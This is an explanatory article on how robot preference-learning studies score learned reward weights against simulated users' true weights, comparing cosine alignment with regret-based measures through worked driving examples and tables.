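# Comparing learned and true reward weights in robot preference learning experiments

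## How a robot learns reward weights from comparisons, and why simulations know the answer

In preference-based reward learning, a robot shows a person two possible movements and the person picks the better one. After a number of such choices, the robot has an estimate of what the person values and how strongly. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, described a version that many later robotics studies build on. They used comparisons because few people can demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and few can say how much numerical reward a movement deserves.

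The estimate is a list of numbers, called weights. To judge a learning method, researchers want to compare its estimate with the correct weights, but they can't look those up for a real person. So they simulate a person with weights they choose, and many score the result by the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the chosen ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the scores researchers use and argued that a cosine close to 1 does not guarantee good robot behaviour.

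### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete movement of the robot. In a driving simulator common in this literature, it is the path of a simulated car on a three-lane road shared with another vehicle. The full trajectory is a long sequence of positions, speeds and steering commands, but the learner uses a much shorter description made of features, which are numbers computed from the trajectory. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses four for the car: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to other vehicles. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses four similar features and averages each over the whole path, so that one drive becomes four numbers. The driving study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds a fifth, a penalty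 for closeness to the edges of the road.

The reward of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is the list of d features and w is the list of d weights, so learning the reward means learning w. The sign of a weight indicates whether the person wants more or less of that feature. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one feature the person would give up for more of the other, such as how much speed for a little more distance from the next car.

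*Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends modeling what people want as a simple weighted sum on the ground that the features themselves can be as complex as one likes. In *APReL*, a software library for these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh give the more practical reason that linearity keeps the probability calculations tractable. The model still depends on having the right features, which a domain expert usually supplies. If no feature records something a passenger cares about, such as the view, no choice of weights will capture it.

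### One round of learning

The learner keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors, called its belief, and updates it after each answer from the user. Before the first answer, it is common to treat all vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely. Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the length because a weight vector w and any positive multiple of it rank all trajectories in the same order.

A round begins with a query, a set of trajectories (usually two) from which the user picks the preferred one. The learner then needs a model of how people pick. The standard one assumes that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher reward, but make mistakes, and make more of them when the two rewards are close. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, call such a person noisily rational and use the softmax formula, which for two trajectories reads:

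P(user picks ξ_A) = exp(R(ξ_A)) / [exp(R(ξ_A)) + exp(R(ξ_B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B)))]

The probability that the user picks one trajectory over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the user is equally likely to pick either. The user has a 73% chance of picking the better trajectory when the difference is 1, and a 95% chance when it is 3.

In this formula, the length of the weight vector also affects how often the user errs, though it doesn't affect how trajectories are ranked. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the user's preferences the same, but a reward difference of 1 becomes 10 and the user almost never errs. Experimenters therefore have to choose a length to set the noise level. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescaled the reward in each environment until the average choice probability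 was 0.9, to make the noise comparable across tasks with very different reward scales.

Once the user has answered, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Weight vectors that made the answer likely gain probability, and vectors that made it unlikely lose some. If the user never erred, choosing ξ_A over ξ_B would mean w · (φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)) ≥ 0, and every vector that violated this inequality would be ruled out. The softmax model allows for errors and never rules a vector out completely, so a vector that lost probability because of a mistaken answer can regain it later.

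After a few answers, the updated belief (the posterior) has no simple formula, so Bıyık and Sadigh represent it with 1,000 weight vectors sampled by an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random-walk procedure. Like Wilde, Kulić and Smith, they use the posterior mean as their estimate ŵ. The mean doesn't capture the posterior's spread. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) point out in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that one well-placed answer can leave the mean pointing in exactly the right direction while the learner is still very uncertain.

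A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, so it matters which two the robot shows. Planning the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable, and the usual methods pick one query at a time, often from a large pool prepared in advance (500,000 random pairs in *Asking Easy Questions*). Three rules for picking it recur in the comparisons between methods:

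- **Volume removal**, from Sadigh and colleagues, picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the current belief, whichever way the user answers.
- **Information gain**, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proposed in its place, picks the query whose answer should most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights, and so favours pairs where the learner cannot predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence.
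- **Maximum regret**, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith, picks two trajectories, each the best one for some plausible weights, such that mistaking either set of weights for the other would be as costly as possible.

Volume removal and information gain are designed for learning the weights themselves, while maximum regret is designed for learning the behaviour that the weights lead to. Maximum regret can leave the weights uncertain where this makes no difference to what the robot does. Scoring the weights could therefore favour a different rule from scoring the behaviour.

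### Why the user is simulated

A robot can learn from comparisons without anyone knowing the true weights, but comparing ŵ with the true weights requires knowing them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) states that the cosine score, and any score that compares the robot's behaviour with the best attainable under the true weights, works only where the experimenter has generated those weights. With real participants, Wilde and colleagues instead checked how well the learned model predicted ten further answers from each participant, and asked the participants to rate the trajectory that the robot had settled on.

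A simulated user is a short program. The experimenter picks a weight vector w* and hides it from the learner. The program answers each query by computing the true reward of each option and applying the choice model. After any number of queries, the experimenter can compare ŵ with w*.

Studies choose w* in different ways. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues drew 100 vectors uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. This makes every direction equally likely, including some that represent preferences no reasonable passenger would hold. For example, Wilde, Kulić and Smith, who sampled the same way, note that a negative weight on heading rewards the car for not following the road. Wilde and Alonso-Mora instead drew each weight between 0 and 1, which rules out such reversed preferences when the features have the right signs. To get a small but varied set of users, Tung, Kumar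 and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generated 1,000 random vectors, grouped them into clusters and used the ten cluster centres. Some experimenters set the weights by hand, as in one driving scenario of *QuickLAP* (2025): 5 for speed, 2.5 for the lane, 20 for leaving the road and 40 for cones. Since studies usually report an average over their simulated users, their results depend on which users they choose.

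Tung and colleagues also ran a study that falls between simulation and real preferences. They told 25 people to prefer robot arm movements that avoid passing over electronics on a cluttered table. The researchers chose weights to match this instruction (−2.0 for electronics and −0.1 for fruit, before rescaling) and treated them as the true weights. But if a participant understood the task a little differently or ignored the instruction, the resulting mismatch between learned and chosen weights would count as the learner's error. The researchers suspect this explains a few outliers.

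Simulation also has a limitation, because the simulated user usually behaves much as the learner assumes. Both use the same features, the same weighted sum and often the same softmax formula. Real people may attend to features that the robot lacks, or may not combine features linearly. In five of the six tasks in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, the simulated user made no mistakes. Wilde, Kulić and Smith did include one mismatch, with a learner that assumed a fixed 85% chance of a correct answer while the simulated users followed softmax. Still, a good score in simulation is mostly evidence that the method can recover the weights of someone whose preferences fit a weighted sum, and it seems best to read it as no more than that.

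### Four trajectories and two estimates

A small example makes the different scores easy to compute by hand. Each trajectory of a car has two features, progress and risk. Risk is counted negatively, so a riskier trajectory has a lower second number. The true weights are w* = (1, 1), so one unit of progress exactly makes up for one unit of risk. The vector is not scaled to length 1, to keep the arithmetic readable. An instance is one concrete planning problem with its start, goal and surroundings. In this instance, the car can take four trajectories.

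| Trajectory | Progress | Risk (counted negatively) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Steady | 6 | −5 | 1.0 |
| Fast | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the risk weight is known to be 1, and the learner gives equal probability to progress weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its mean estimate for progress and risk is (1, 1), which happens to match the true weights. The robot shows the simulated user Careful and Fast. Careful's true reward is higher by 1, so the user picks it with probability 0.73. Suppose the user does pick it. A user with a progress weight of 0.5 would have made that choice with probability 0.99, and one with a weight of 1.5 with probability 0.05. After the update, the progress weights 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have probabilities of about 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03, and the mean estimate is (0.73, 1). The user chose the option with the higher true reward,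 but the estimate moved away from the true weights because the choice was evidence only that the progress weight is not too high.

The next query compares Fast with Detour. The user picks Fast with probability 0.62. If they do, the candidate with progress weight 0.5 is nearly ruled out, because that choice had a probability of only 0.02 under it, and the mean becomes (1.03, 1). If the user errs and picks Detour, the mean becomes (0.61, 1) and the learner will need more queries to recover. Real learners use the same method with thousands of candidates and more features.

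Now take two estimates that a learner might hand over at the end:

- **Estimate A** is (1.2, 1). It overrates progress by a fifth.
- **Estimate B** is (0, 1). It gives progress no value at all.

The robot passes its estimate to a planner, the procedure that finds the best trajectory for given weights, which here means the highest-scoring of the four. On paper A looks like a near miss and B like a failure. Whether that verdict is right depends on which of these questions one asks about an estimate:

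1. Does it point in the same direction as the true weights?
2. Does the planner, when it uses the estimate, choose a trajectory with a high true reward?
3. Does it put trajectories in the same order as the true weights do?

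## Cosine alignment: what it measures and what it depends on

Alignment answers the question about direction with one number between −1 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle θ between the learned and the true weights:

alignment = cos θ = (w* · ŵ) / (‖w*‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The numerator is the sum, over all features, of the learned weight times the true weight. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where the length ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An alignment of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. An alignment of −1 means the learner has the user's preferences exactly backwards.

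In the car example, the true weights are (1, 1). Estimate A, (1.2, 1), is nearly perfect by this measure, with a cosine of 2.2 / (1.414 × 1.562) = 0.996 and an angular error of 5.2°. Estimate B, (0, 1), is poor, with a cosine of 1 / (1.414 × 1) = 0.707 and an angular error of 45°.

### From 2017 to 2026

Later papers trace the score to Sadigh and colleagues, who wanted to show that their method converges to the desired reward faster than competing methods. Bıyık and Sadigh gave the formula above in 2018, with the posterior mean as ŵ. They noted that it can test convergence, since a value close to 1 means the estimate is close to the true vector.

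Researchers usually plot alignment against the number of queries, so they can express an improvement as queries saved. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had the simulated user demonstrate one good trajectory and then answer comparisons. A learner without the demonstration needed 30 queries in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task to reach the alignment that one demonstration and 10 queries gave.

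"Convergence" can also mean only that the alignment curve has gone flat, which can happen at 0.95 or at 0.6. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues looked for the first three consecutive alignment values within 0.02 of each other to tune a rule for when to stop asking.

Bıyık, Sadigh and Nima Anari kept the cosine alignment formula in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), though they acknowledged that recent work had found drawbacks in it. They added a second score, the log-likelihood of held-out answers, which is higher when the learned model gives more probability to answers it was not trained on. They decided against regret because they were studying how to learn a reward, not how to optimize one.

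Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 are divided on whether to report alignment. *Improving through Interaction* still reports it alongside regret and treats the two as complementary. Tung and colleagues instead report a correlation between true and learned rewards, although their algorithm uses the cosine internally to pick candidate weight vectors that differ. An earlier version of their work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reported the difference in reward, the accuracy of the policy and Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) also learn a weighted sum but score it by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights rank highest.

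Cosine alignment is not a useful measure for some newer methods. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the reward with a neural network and scores the resulting behaviour by its true reward. Reordering a network's internal units changes its list of parameters but not the reward it computes, so the angle between two such lists is a poor measure of whether the rewards agree.

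### Degrees, weight error and squared error

Cosines close to 1 tend to make alignment look better than it is. For small angles in radians, 1 − cos θ is roughly θ²/2, so tripling the angle makes the gap between the cosine and 1 about nine times as large. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 looks modest, but it means the angle has more than tripled.

Some studies convert the score into a weight error, ½(1 − cos θ), which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for the opposite direction. This error contains the same information as alignment but makes large angles look even smaller. To illustrate the angles, the last column of the table below gives the factor by which the learner would overrate one feature relative to the other if there were only two features and the user valued them equally.

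| Alignment | Angular error | Weight error | Squared distance between unit vectors | One feature overrated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.005 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.025 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.050 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.707 | 45° | 0.146 | 0.59 | no limit (the other weight is 0) |

A robot can have an alignment of 0.90, which many readers would consider good, and still give one feature almost three times the weight of another when their true weights are equal.

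Another variant is the mean squared weight error, which is the average squared difference between the learned and true weights. If both weight vectors have length 1, the squared differences sum to 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so this too is alignment in another form. Otherwise, the error also depends on the vectors' lengths. For example, an estimate of (2, 2) for a user with weights (1, 1) has perfect alignment but a summed squared error of 2.

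*ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences outside robotics, reports a squared error of this kind and describes it as a measure of how well the learned weights recover the direction of the true reward. That description is accurate only when the learned and true weight vectors have the same length. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık lists mean squared error, log-likelihood and the learned policy's reward as metrics for experiments in which the answers come from several reward functions at once.

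### What happens to the length of the vector

Cosine alignment ignores the length of the weight vectors. This is right when the weights are used to choose a trajectory, because length doesn't affect how trajectories are ranked. A score that separated (10, 10) from (1, 1) would penalize a difference that doesn't affect the robot's behaviour.

If the user never errs, the answers contain no information about the length of the weight vector. For that case, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* finds weights that satisfy all the answers and then rescales them so that their absolute values add up to 1.

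If the user follows the softmax model, however, the length of the weight vector sets the noise level, and alignment ignores length. An estimate of (10, 10) has an alignment of 1 with the true weights (1, 1), but it predicts this user's answers badly. On the query between Careful and Fast, it gives Careful a probability of 0.99995, when the true probability is 0.73. Its average log-likelihood per answer on this query is −2.69, compared with −0.58 for the correct weights and −0.69 for giving each answer a probability of 0.5. The held-out log-likelihood that Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh added would reveal this error.

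Many papers include a rationality coefficient, β, that multiplies the reward in the choice model. Only the product of β and the weights affects the probabilities, so halving the weights and doubling β changes nothing. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) treats β as unknown and fixes it at 1 during learning. Its simulated users each have three weights, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 125 combinations. Users with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1) want the same behaviour, but at the same β the second user answers more consistently. For the user with weights (0, 0, 0), who has no preferences, the cosine is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

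Restricting the length of the weight vector to at most 1, as many learners do, can change its direction by altering the balance between features. Merker and colleagues simulated users who attended only to the features that the robot was unsure about. As answers came in, the learned weights on those features grew, and the length limit forced the other weights to shrink.

### Dependence on units

A feature's value depends on its unit, and so does its weight. Suppose the experimenter measures risk in a unit ten times as large. Careful's risk changes from −0.5 to −0.05, and the user's risk weight must increase from 1 to 10 to describe the same preferences. Careful's true reward is still 2 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. Multiplying the risk weight in both estimates by 10 also leaves every learned reward unchanged.

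| Risk weights | True weights | Alignment of A | Alignment of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | (1, 1) | 0.996 | 0.707 |
| Ten times larger | (1, 10) | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
| Ten times smaller | (1, 0.1) | 0.9999 | 0.0995 |

Estimate B predicts the same answers and leads to the same trajectories in all three rows, but its angular error is 45°, 5.7° or 84.3° depending on the choice of unit. In the second row it scores about as well as A did in the first.

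If one feature's unit makes its weight much larger than all the others, alignment depends almost entirely on whether the learner gets that weight's sign right. An experimenter who leaves distances in metres and angles in radians is therefore choosing which weights count most, probably without meaning to.

Standardizing the features partly solves this problem. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues scaled each feature to have a variance of 1 over trajectories produced by uniformly random actions. Each weight then measures how much the reward changes when its feature changes by one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable. But the scaling depends on how the robot acts. A car steered at random may wander across all lanes while hardly varying its speed, so the scaling would be different for cars that drive sensibly. The correlation that Tung and colleagues report avoids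 the problem because it compares rewards, which do not change with the features' units.

Units also affect the preferences of the simulated users. When an experimenter draws true weights uniformly from the unit sphere, changing a feature's unit without converting the weights to match produces a different population of users. In the example, people who care equally about progress and risk would become people who care ten times more about one of them. Two studies with the same robot, features and sampling rule but different units could therefore differ both in how they score the learner and in which users it learns from.

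### Dependence on the chance level

An alignment of 0.75 sounds like substantial learning, and in some studies it would be. In others a blind guess gets as much.

If the true weights come from the whole unit sphere, a random guess has an average alignment of 0, because it is as likely to point away from them as towards them. The standard deviation is 1/√d for d features, which is 0.5 with 4 features and 0.18 with 32. *Improving through Interaction* covers that range, and with 32 features the information-gain rule averaged an alignment of only 0.37 over the learning process. A single random direction scores above 0.37 about 27% of the time with 4 features and less than 2% of the time with 32, so that score is weak evidence of learning with 4 features but fairly strong evidence with 32.

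When all weights are positive, however, two independently drawn vectors already point in roughly the same direction, since neither has a negative entry. Wilde and Alonso-Mora, for example, drew each true weight between 0 and 1. The average product of two such weights is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, so with many features the cosine is about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75. With few features it is higher on average, at 0.84 for two and a little under 0.8 for four. A learner that gives every feature equal weight, without asking the user anything, averages about 0.87 with many features.

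*Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper about personalizing image generation, fits five non-negative weights to the choices of synthetic users. The fitted weights reach a cosine of 0.869 with the true weights for a user who weighs all five equally, and 0.870 for another whose weights lie between 0.17 and 0.24. The paper calls recovery "less accurate" in these cases, but a reader who saw only the cosines might think them good. Weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 would average roughly 0.88 for the first user and 0.87 for the second, and equal weights would give cosines of 1 and 0.99.

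The cosine is still useful for comparing methods within one study, where every method is tested with the same users. But its absolute value should be reported with a baseline, most naturally the learner's score before its first query.

### Dependence on how the posterior is summarized

A Bayesian learner produces many sampled weight vectors, which researchers reduce to a single cosine in one of two ways. Bıyık and Sadigh average the samples, then take the cosine of the mean. *Asking Easy Questions* takes the cosine of each of 100 samples and averages those. The 2020 article on demonstrations, the 2022 thesis and *Improving through Interaction* also average cosines, while Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh returned to the cosine of the mean in 2024. Most of these papers call the result "alignment", and several credit it to Sadigh and colleagues, whichever form they use.

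A line of algebra connects the two. Let the samples w₁, …, w_M and the true weights all have length 1, and let w̄ be the mean of the samples. Then

(1/M) Σ w* · wᵢ = w* · w̄ = ‖w̄‖ × cos(angle between w̄ and w*)

The left side is the average of the cosines. The right side is the cosine of the mean, multiplied by the length of the mean vector. If the samples agree closely, that length is near 1 and the two scores nearly coincide. If they point in many directions they partly cancel, the mean vector is short, and the average cosine falls well below the cosine of the mean. (When samples have different lengths, the identity holds after scaling each to length 1, and the mean of the scaled samples may point in a slightly different direction from the ordinary posterior mean.)

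The cosine of the mean can be higher than the average cosine of the samples. If two samples lie at 45° on either side of the true direction, their mean points exactly the right way and scores 1, while their average cosine is 0.707. Mirenzi and Admoni describe the extreme case, where a single well-placed answer points the mean in the right direction. Suppose there are four features, the user never errs and the initial belief covers all directions evenly. One answer rules out half of the directions. If the query lies exactly along the true weights, the cosine of the mean is then 1, and the average cosine is 0.42.

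Whether the cosine of the posterior mean or the average cosine is better depends on the purpose. If a robot plans with the posterior mean, the cosine of the mean describes the weights it will use. The average cosine also reflects the learner's remaining uncertainty, so it seems preferable for judging whether learning is finished. Scores of 0.9 from two papers are not equivalent if the papers summarize the posterior differently. *Improving through Interaction* also averages alignment over all rounds of questioning, so faster learning raises its figures, and they aren't final scores.

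### The case for alignment

Researchers keep using cosine alignment despite these dependencies in large part because it is easy to compute. It takes a few multiplications, while any score based on behaviour needs a planner to find the best trajectory for the learned weights, often again after every query and for every simulated user. The user study in *Asking Easy Questions*, for example, showed participants the trajectories that each method's learned weights led to, but left out the Fetch robot arm because optimizing its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

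Because alignment is computed without a planner, it also excludes planning errors. A behavioural score can't distinguish a poor trajectory caused by wrong weights from one caused by a search that got stuck. To isolate the learning problem, Bıyık and Sadigh included an artificial test system whose control inputs are the features themselves, so the dynamics play no part in comparing the methods.

If ŵ is an exact positive multiple of w*, the best trajectory for ŵ is also the best one for the user. This holds in every instance with the same features, including untested ones.

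No score computed on a fixed set of instances gives that assurance, and a 2020 article by Bıyık and colleagues illustrates why one might want it. Participants taught a robot arm by demonstration to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In several cases the robot learned too large a weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one of the test scenes, the obstacle was closer to the arm than in training, and the robot didn't try to reach the goal because the learned penalty for going near the obstacle outweighed the learned reward for reaching the goal. The participants' true weights were unknown, so nobody could have computed a cosine. But the fault was in the balance of the learned weights, and a new arrangement of the same features was enough to reveal it.

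Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh argue for continuing to use measures of reward learning. If a study is meant to produce a description of what a person values, for use on other robots or in other surroundings, then it is reasonable to measure how accurate that description is. The argument is less convincing where the weights are only a means to one robot's behaviour, as they are in much of this work.

The guarantee also applies only when the alignment is exactly 1, which no learner reaches with a finite number of noisy answers. At 0.99 or 0.996, the planner may still choose the user's favourite trajectory or a much worse one, depending on which trajectories are available, and the formula does not include them.

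## Regret: the reward lost by acting on the learned weights

Regret takes the available trajectories into account. It is the true reward that a user loses because the robot plans with the learned weights and not the true ones. An experimenter computes it in three steps:

1. Run the planner with the learned weights ŵ. It returns the trajectory with the highest learned reward, ξ̂.
2. Score ξ̂ with the true weights w*.
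3. Subtract that score from the highest true reward that any available trajectory attains.

If ξ* is the trajectory with the highest true reward, then

regret = w* · φ(ξ*) − w* · φ(ξ̂) = w* · (φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂))

The learned weights affect the result only through the planner's choice of ξ̂. In the car example, the planner sees these rewards:

| Trajectory | True reward | Reward under Estimate A | Reward under Estimate B |
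|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Steady | 1.0 | 2.2 | −5 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| Detour | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |

With Estimate A, the planner picks Fast, and the user loses 1.0 of an attainable reward of 1.5. With Estimate B, it picks Careful, and the user loses nothing, even though B's angular error is 45° and A's is only 5.2°. The second form of the equation shows that A causes a loss because Fast brings 8 more units of progress than Careful but also 9 more units of risk, and this user cares equally about a unit of each.

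Changing a feature's unit moved B's angular error between 5.7° and 84.3°, but it leaves B's regret at 0 because the rewards stay the same. Unlike an angle, though, regret depends on which vector is the true one. If (1.2, 1) were the true weights and (1, 1) the estimate, the planner would pick Careful, worth 1.9, over Fast, worth 2.5, for a regret of 0.6. The maximum-regret rule of Wilde, Kulić and Smith therefore adds the two regrets obtained with each vector taken as the true one.

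### From trajectories to policies

The same plan can turn out differently when pedestrians or other drivers move unpredictably. In such tasks the planner returns a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and one policy can produce many trajectories. Its expected features Φ(π) are the average of φ(ξ) over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected true reward is simply w* · Φ(π), and

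regret = w* · (Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂))

where π* is the best policy for the true weights and π̂ the best for the learned ones. Suppose traffic turns an attempt at Careful into Fast one time in five. The expected features are 0.8 × (2, −0.5) + 0.2 × (10, −9.5) = (3.6, −2.3), and the expected true reward is 1.3. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this form with discounting, so that features count for less the later they occur.

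Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use regret to evaluate a robot moving among pedestrians. They simulated each of its seven possible actions 50 times per scene to get a spread of outcomes. They then measured, on held-out scenes, how much value the robot lost by taking the action the learned model ranked highest. Some simulated users overweighted rare outcomes and minded losses more than they enjoyed gains, so the value they placed on an action was not a weighted sum of expected features. A learner that modelled these tendencies had lower regret with such users than one that assumed plain expected reward, but higher regret with users who fitted that assumption. The risk-aware learner also estimates how the user treats risk, which the angle between weight vectors would not measure.

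### Absolute loss, ratios and the range

A loss of 1.0 may be trivial or disastrous, depending on the scale of the reward: multiplying all true weights by ten multiplies the regret by ten. Studies therefore often normalise it, in one of several ways:

| Score | Formula | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute regret | best − chosen | 1.0 | 0 |
| Relative reward | chosen / best | 0.33 | 1 |
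| Relative regret | 1 − chosen / best | 0.67 | 0 |
| Range-normalised regret | (best − chosen) / (best − worst) | 0.67 | 0 |

"Best", "chosen" and "worst" are true rewards. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prefer relative reward to absolute regret in their experiments because relative reward lies between 0 and 1 and, like alignment, has its optimum at 1.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith work with costs, where lower is better, and define the path error as chosen cost / best cost − 1. If the robot's path costs 40% more than the best one, the path error is 0.4. The error has no upper limit. For their driving tasks, which use a reward instead of a cost, they redefined the regret in their query rule as one minus the ratio, which is the relative regret in the table.

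Relative and range-normalised regret agree for Estimate A only because the worst trajectory, Detour, happens to have a true reward of 0. Suppose the experimenter replaces the risk feature with a safety score equal to 10 minus the amount of risk. Careful now has a safety of 9.5 and Fast 0.5, and every true reward goes up by 10. The simulated user still gives the same answers with the same probabilities, since these depend on differences in reward, and the planner still picks the same trajectories. But A's relative regret drops from 67% to under 9%. Other constants do stranger things:

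| Added to every true reward | Careful (best) | Fast (chosen by A) | Absolute regret | Relative reward | Range-normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 67% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 67% |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1 | 67% |
| −1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 | undefined | 67% |
| −3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 67% |

When the best reward is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value. At a best reward of 0.05, A's relative reward would be −19, and a few instances like that would dominate an average. When all rewards are negative, the plain ratio exceeds 1 for a bad choice, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert it, which gives 0.6 in the last row. In one of their examples, where path length and jerk both count negatively, the best path has a reward of −5.84 and the learned path −6.36, so the inverted ratio is 0.92. They say a normalisation is needed where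 rewards can have either sign.

Dividing by the range is the obvious candidate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue for it in *STARC*, a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, because they think the useful question is how much reward one might lose relative to the total available. Wilde and colleagues also use the range in their work on scale feedback, where users move a slider to show how much they prefer one trajectory over another. Their simulated user pushes the slider to its end once the difference in reward reaches a set fraction of the range.

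The range has its own weakness because it depends on the worst trajectory, which may be one that no sensible planner would consider. Adding a fifth trajectory to the car example, Crash, with no progress and a risk of −20, doesn't change the planner's choice under either estimate. But it increases the range from 1.5 to 21.5 and reduces A's normalised regret from 67% to under 5%. If a study reported the best, chosen and worst true rewards, readers could compute whichever score they trust.

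Absolute regret may be more meaningful in preference learning than Skalse and colleagues suggest. Under the softmax model, the scale of the reward determines how often the user errs, so it is not arbitrary. A regret of 1.0 means that a user comparing the best trajectory with the robot's choice would pick the best one 73% of the time. With a regret of 0.1, the user would pick it only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. This interpretation holds only if the user's answers are noisy and the experimenter had some reason for choosing the noise level.

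Averaging regret over users brings back the scale problem. Suppose a second user has true weights (0, 1) and so cares only about risk. Careful is worth −0.5 to this user and Fast −9.5, so acting on Estimate A gives a regret of 9. The mean absolute regret over the two users is then 5.0, nearly all of it from the second. The range-normalised losses are 67% and 100%, so normalising gives the two users more equal influence on the average.

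### The planner's own mistakes

In continuous tasks, planners often fail to find the best trajectory, so regret includes the planner's errors as well as the learner's. This is partly why Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and later Skalse and colleagues object to scoring learned rewards by the behaviour they produce.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith had this problem in their driving experiments, where they planned with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser that improves a trajectory step by step and may stop at one that is only better than its neighbours. To reduce the effect, they sampled a table of paths in advance and replaced the path L-BFGS returned whenever a stored one scored better under the same weights. The resulting path is at least as good as every path in the table, but it could still be worse than the true optimum. Their mobile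 robot task didn't have this problem because it used a lattice planner, which searches a finite network of movements and always finds the best path in it.

A planning error can make an estimate look better. If the planner failed to find Fast when given Estimate A and returned Steady instead, the regret would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The planner can also fail on the true weights, which makes the benchmark too low. Suppose it returns Steady for the true weights, with a reward of 1.0, but finds Careful for Estimate B. Estimate B then has a regret of −0.5.

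Negative regret therefore always indicates a planning error. Another check is to score ξ*, the best trajectory found for the true weights, with the learned weights. If ξ* scores higher than the trajectory that the planner returned for the learned weights, the planner failed to find the best trajectory for those weights, and at least part of the regret may come from planning rather than learning.

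### One instance at a time

Regret also depends on the robot's environment. In *CRED*, Tung and colleagues note that the environment determines which trajectories are possible and what features they have, since the same path may cross grass in one map and gravel in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that learns to carry dishes around a kitchen. Its regret in that kitchen does not directly show how well it would work in another.

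Regret depends on the instances the experimenter chooses as well as on the formula. If each instance has one trajectory that is best for nearly all users, all learners will have low regret.

### A pass mark: value alignment verification

Brown and colleagues use regret to decide whether an agent is good enough. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected true reward is within ε of the best attainable. In the car example, which has only one decision, the policy from Estimate B passes for any ε, and the policy from Estimate A passes only if ε is at least 1.0. In larger problems this is a strict standard, because a policy that is optimal in 99 states but loses more than ε in the hundredth fails, however low its average regret.

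The tolerance is in units of reward, so it has the same scale problem as absolute regret. Brown and colleagues rescale each reward function by its range before comparing the functions directly.

Their aim is a short test, a kind of driving test for agents, that passes few bad agents and fails few good ones. For ε = 0 and an agent that maximises some weighted sum of the same features, the test does not require planning with the agent's weights. The tester takes the best option under the true weights and checks that the agent's weights also favour it over each inferior option. For the car, with p as the agent's weight on progress and r as its weight on risk, the conditions are:

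- Careful over Steady: −4p + 4.5r > 0
- Careful over Fast: −8p + 9r > 0
- Careful over Detour: p + 0.5r > 0

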